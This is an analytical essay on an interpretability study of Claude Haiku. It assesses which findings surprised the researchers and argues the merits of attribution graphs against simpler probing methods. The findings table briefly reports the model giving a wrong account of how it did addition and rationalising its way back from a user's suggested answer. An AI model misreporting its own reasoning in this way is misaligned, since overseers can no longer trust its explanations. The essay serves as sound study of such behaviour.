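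Claude's decision to decline a question falls between the expected and the surprising findings. Anthropic calls it "counter-intuitive" that Claude declines by default and answers only when something inhibits this reluctance, but Lindsey and colleagues don't list the default among their surprises. They had gone looking for a circuit that prevents invented answers, so they expected some mechanism of this kind. It is less obvious that the mechanism is on by default and that familiar names turn it off. A result can be counter-intuitive to a general reader without having surprised the researchers, so Anthropic's description doesn't settle what the team expected.

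The researchers report being surprised that activating the unknown-name features didn't make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. Unlike their other surprises, this result counted against their explanation instead of revealing a new mechanism.

The shared features for English, French and Chinese don't seem to have surprised anyone. Perrigo notes that researchers had conjectured for years that language models work in a space outside any one language, and earlier studies had supported the idea. Chris Olah, who led the research, told him that the paper was the most detailed account yet of how this happens. Anthropic also mentions hints of shared grammatical mechanisms in smaller models.

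The table sets the main findings side by side. Where it gives no expectation, the researchers didn't state one.

| Finding | Stated expectation | Reported reaction | Earlier published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes chosen before the line | Improvisation, with sound and sense combined at the end | Surprise | Readable future tokens (2023); topics stored on line breaks, look-ahead in chess and signs of planning in larger language models (2024) |
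| Addition by parallel paths | None | Surprise at the overall structure | Last digit and rough size separated in GPT-2 XL (2024); rules (2024); dials (2025) |
| Lookup features reused in other texts | None | Surprise | None cited |
| Intermediate sums marked as such | None | Surprise | None cited |
| Features shared between languages | None | No surprise reported | Several studies, including Wendler and colleagues (2024) |
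| Declining by default | A circuit that prevents invented answers | "Counter-intuitive" in the summary, but not on the paper's list | Features that cause refusals for unknown names, found by Ferrando and colleagues (2024) |
| General known-answer features | Features for a famous name suppress the unknown-name features | Not anticipated | Known-entity features, also found by Ferrando and colleagues (2024) |
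| Wrong account of its own addition | None | "Strikingly" in the summary, but not on the paper's list | Related studies of unfaithful written reasoning |
| Working backwards from a user's answer | "A clear guess" of the result | No surprise reported | Rationalised answers, found by Turpin and colleagues (2023) |

### How reliable are the reports of surprise?

Lindsey and colleagues did not formally record their hypotheses before seeing the results, and they made no blinded comparison. They say the graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this a "subjective answer". Everything they and Anthropic have published about these expectations dates from after the results were in. People often misremember what they used to think, and a team that has built a new instrument has some incentive to remember its discoveries as unexpected.

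A surprising circuit is more likely to seem worth publishing than one that works as expected, so we can't use the number of surprises in the paper to estimate how often attribution graphs of Haiku would surprise the researchers who make them.

The report of surprise about rhyme deserves more weight than the others because the authors specified what they had expected instead. A specific expectation that turned out wrong is easier to believe than a general statement that a result was unexpected. The paper, the summary and the press agree on what the authors had expected, but these accounts all go back to the same team, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

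If the account is right, it also makes one kind of bias less likely. Researchers choose how to label and group features, and a team hoping to find planning would be more tempted to read it into an ambiguous graph than a team looking for improvisation. This slightly supports the finding, but the interventions on the line break are much stronger evidence. The surprise matters mainly to the argument that researchers need tools like attribution graphs.

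A better test of that argument would take fairly little effort. Before computing a graph, the team could ask researchers who know the field to describe the circuit they expect, in enough detail that the description could be proved wrong. Someone who doesn't know who wrote each description could then compare them with the graph and the intervention results. This would show which parts of a circuit experts can already predict, and help distinguish findings that surprised one team from those that were new to everyone.

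### The case for looking without a hypothesis

Lindsey and colleagues want a tool that assumes as little as possible about what is inside a model, because training can produce mechanisms nobody anticipated. Once researchers have the right hypothesis, they may be able to test it with something as simple as a probe. But the team expects that coming up with the hypothesis will often be the hardest part, and that it will get harder as models become more capable.

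The authors compare their approach with one they call "guess and probe", in which researchers guess a mechanism, build a test for it, and repeat until a guess is right. In an invented example, if the right mechanism takes eight guesses and each test takes three days to build, the work takes 24 days. Some tests are also hard to build. To look for planned rhymes with a probe, researchers would have to collect many poems by the model and train a classifier to predict each line's last word before the model writes it. To find features for saying "Austin", they would have to distinguish them from features for saying any capital.

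Lindsey and colleagues accept that researchers don't need to guess some details. If the only unknown is the layer or token at which something happens, a computer can try them all. This works as long as the possibilities only add up, but it can take a great deal of computation when researchers have to test combinations.

Most of the effort in using attribution graphs goes into training the transcoder at the start. After that, the team says, an experienced researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, although checking it can take longer. These times apply when the method works. If every graph took two hours and only a quarter gave a satisfying result, each success would take about eight hours of reading. That is still quick compared with starting a research project from scratch, but it excludes the effort of training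 the transcoder.

The main reply is that simpler tools can do a great deal once somebody has had the idea. Maar and colleagues propose "much simpler techniques" for detecting planned rhymes, which need no transcoder. They also show how widely the behaviour occurs, which the Haiku graphs could not. But they present the Haiku study as the earlier evidence for the behaviour they set out to measure, which supports the other side of the argument.

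Lindsey and colleagues describe a probe for planned rhymes, much like the one Ma and Rui later built. A simple tool like this can find a rhyme that the model hardly uses. An attribution graph can also mislead, but it traces a path to the output, so it is at least designed to show what the model uses.

Some of these findings would have been harder to guess in advance than others. Researchers had already proposed the general idea of planning, and they could have found that it happens at the line break by testing every token. For addition, others had found the split between last digit and rough size using different methods. The argument for looking without a hypothesis is strongest for findings such as the reuse of a lookup feature in journal citations, because it is hard to imagine anyone proposing the right test in advance.

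Lindsey and colleagues expect simpler methods to keep making substantial contributions, especially if AI systems help generate hypotheses and check them automatically, and they don't claim that their approach should replace these methods. Such automation would also weaken part of the case for their own approach. If a machine can propose and test thousands of mechanisms with little effort, a wrong guess wastes much less work, and the advantage of a graph will lie mostly in finding mechanisms that neither people nor machines would otherwise propose.
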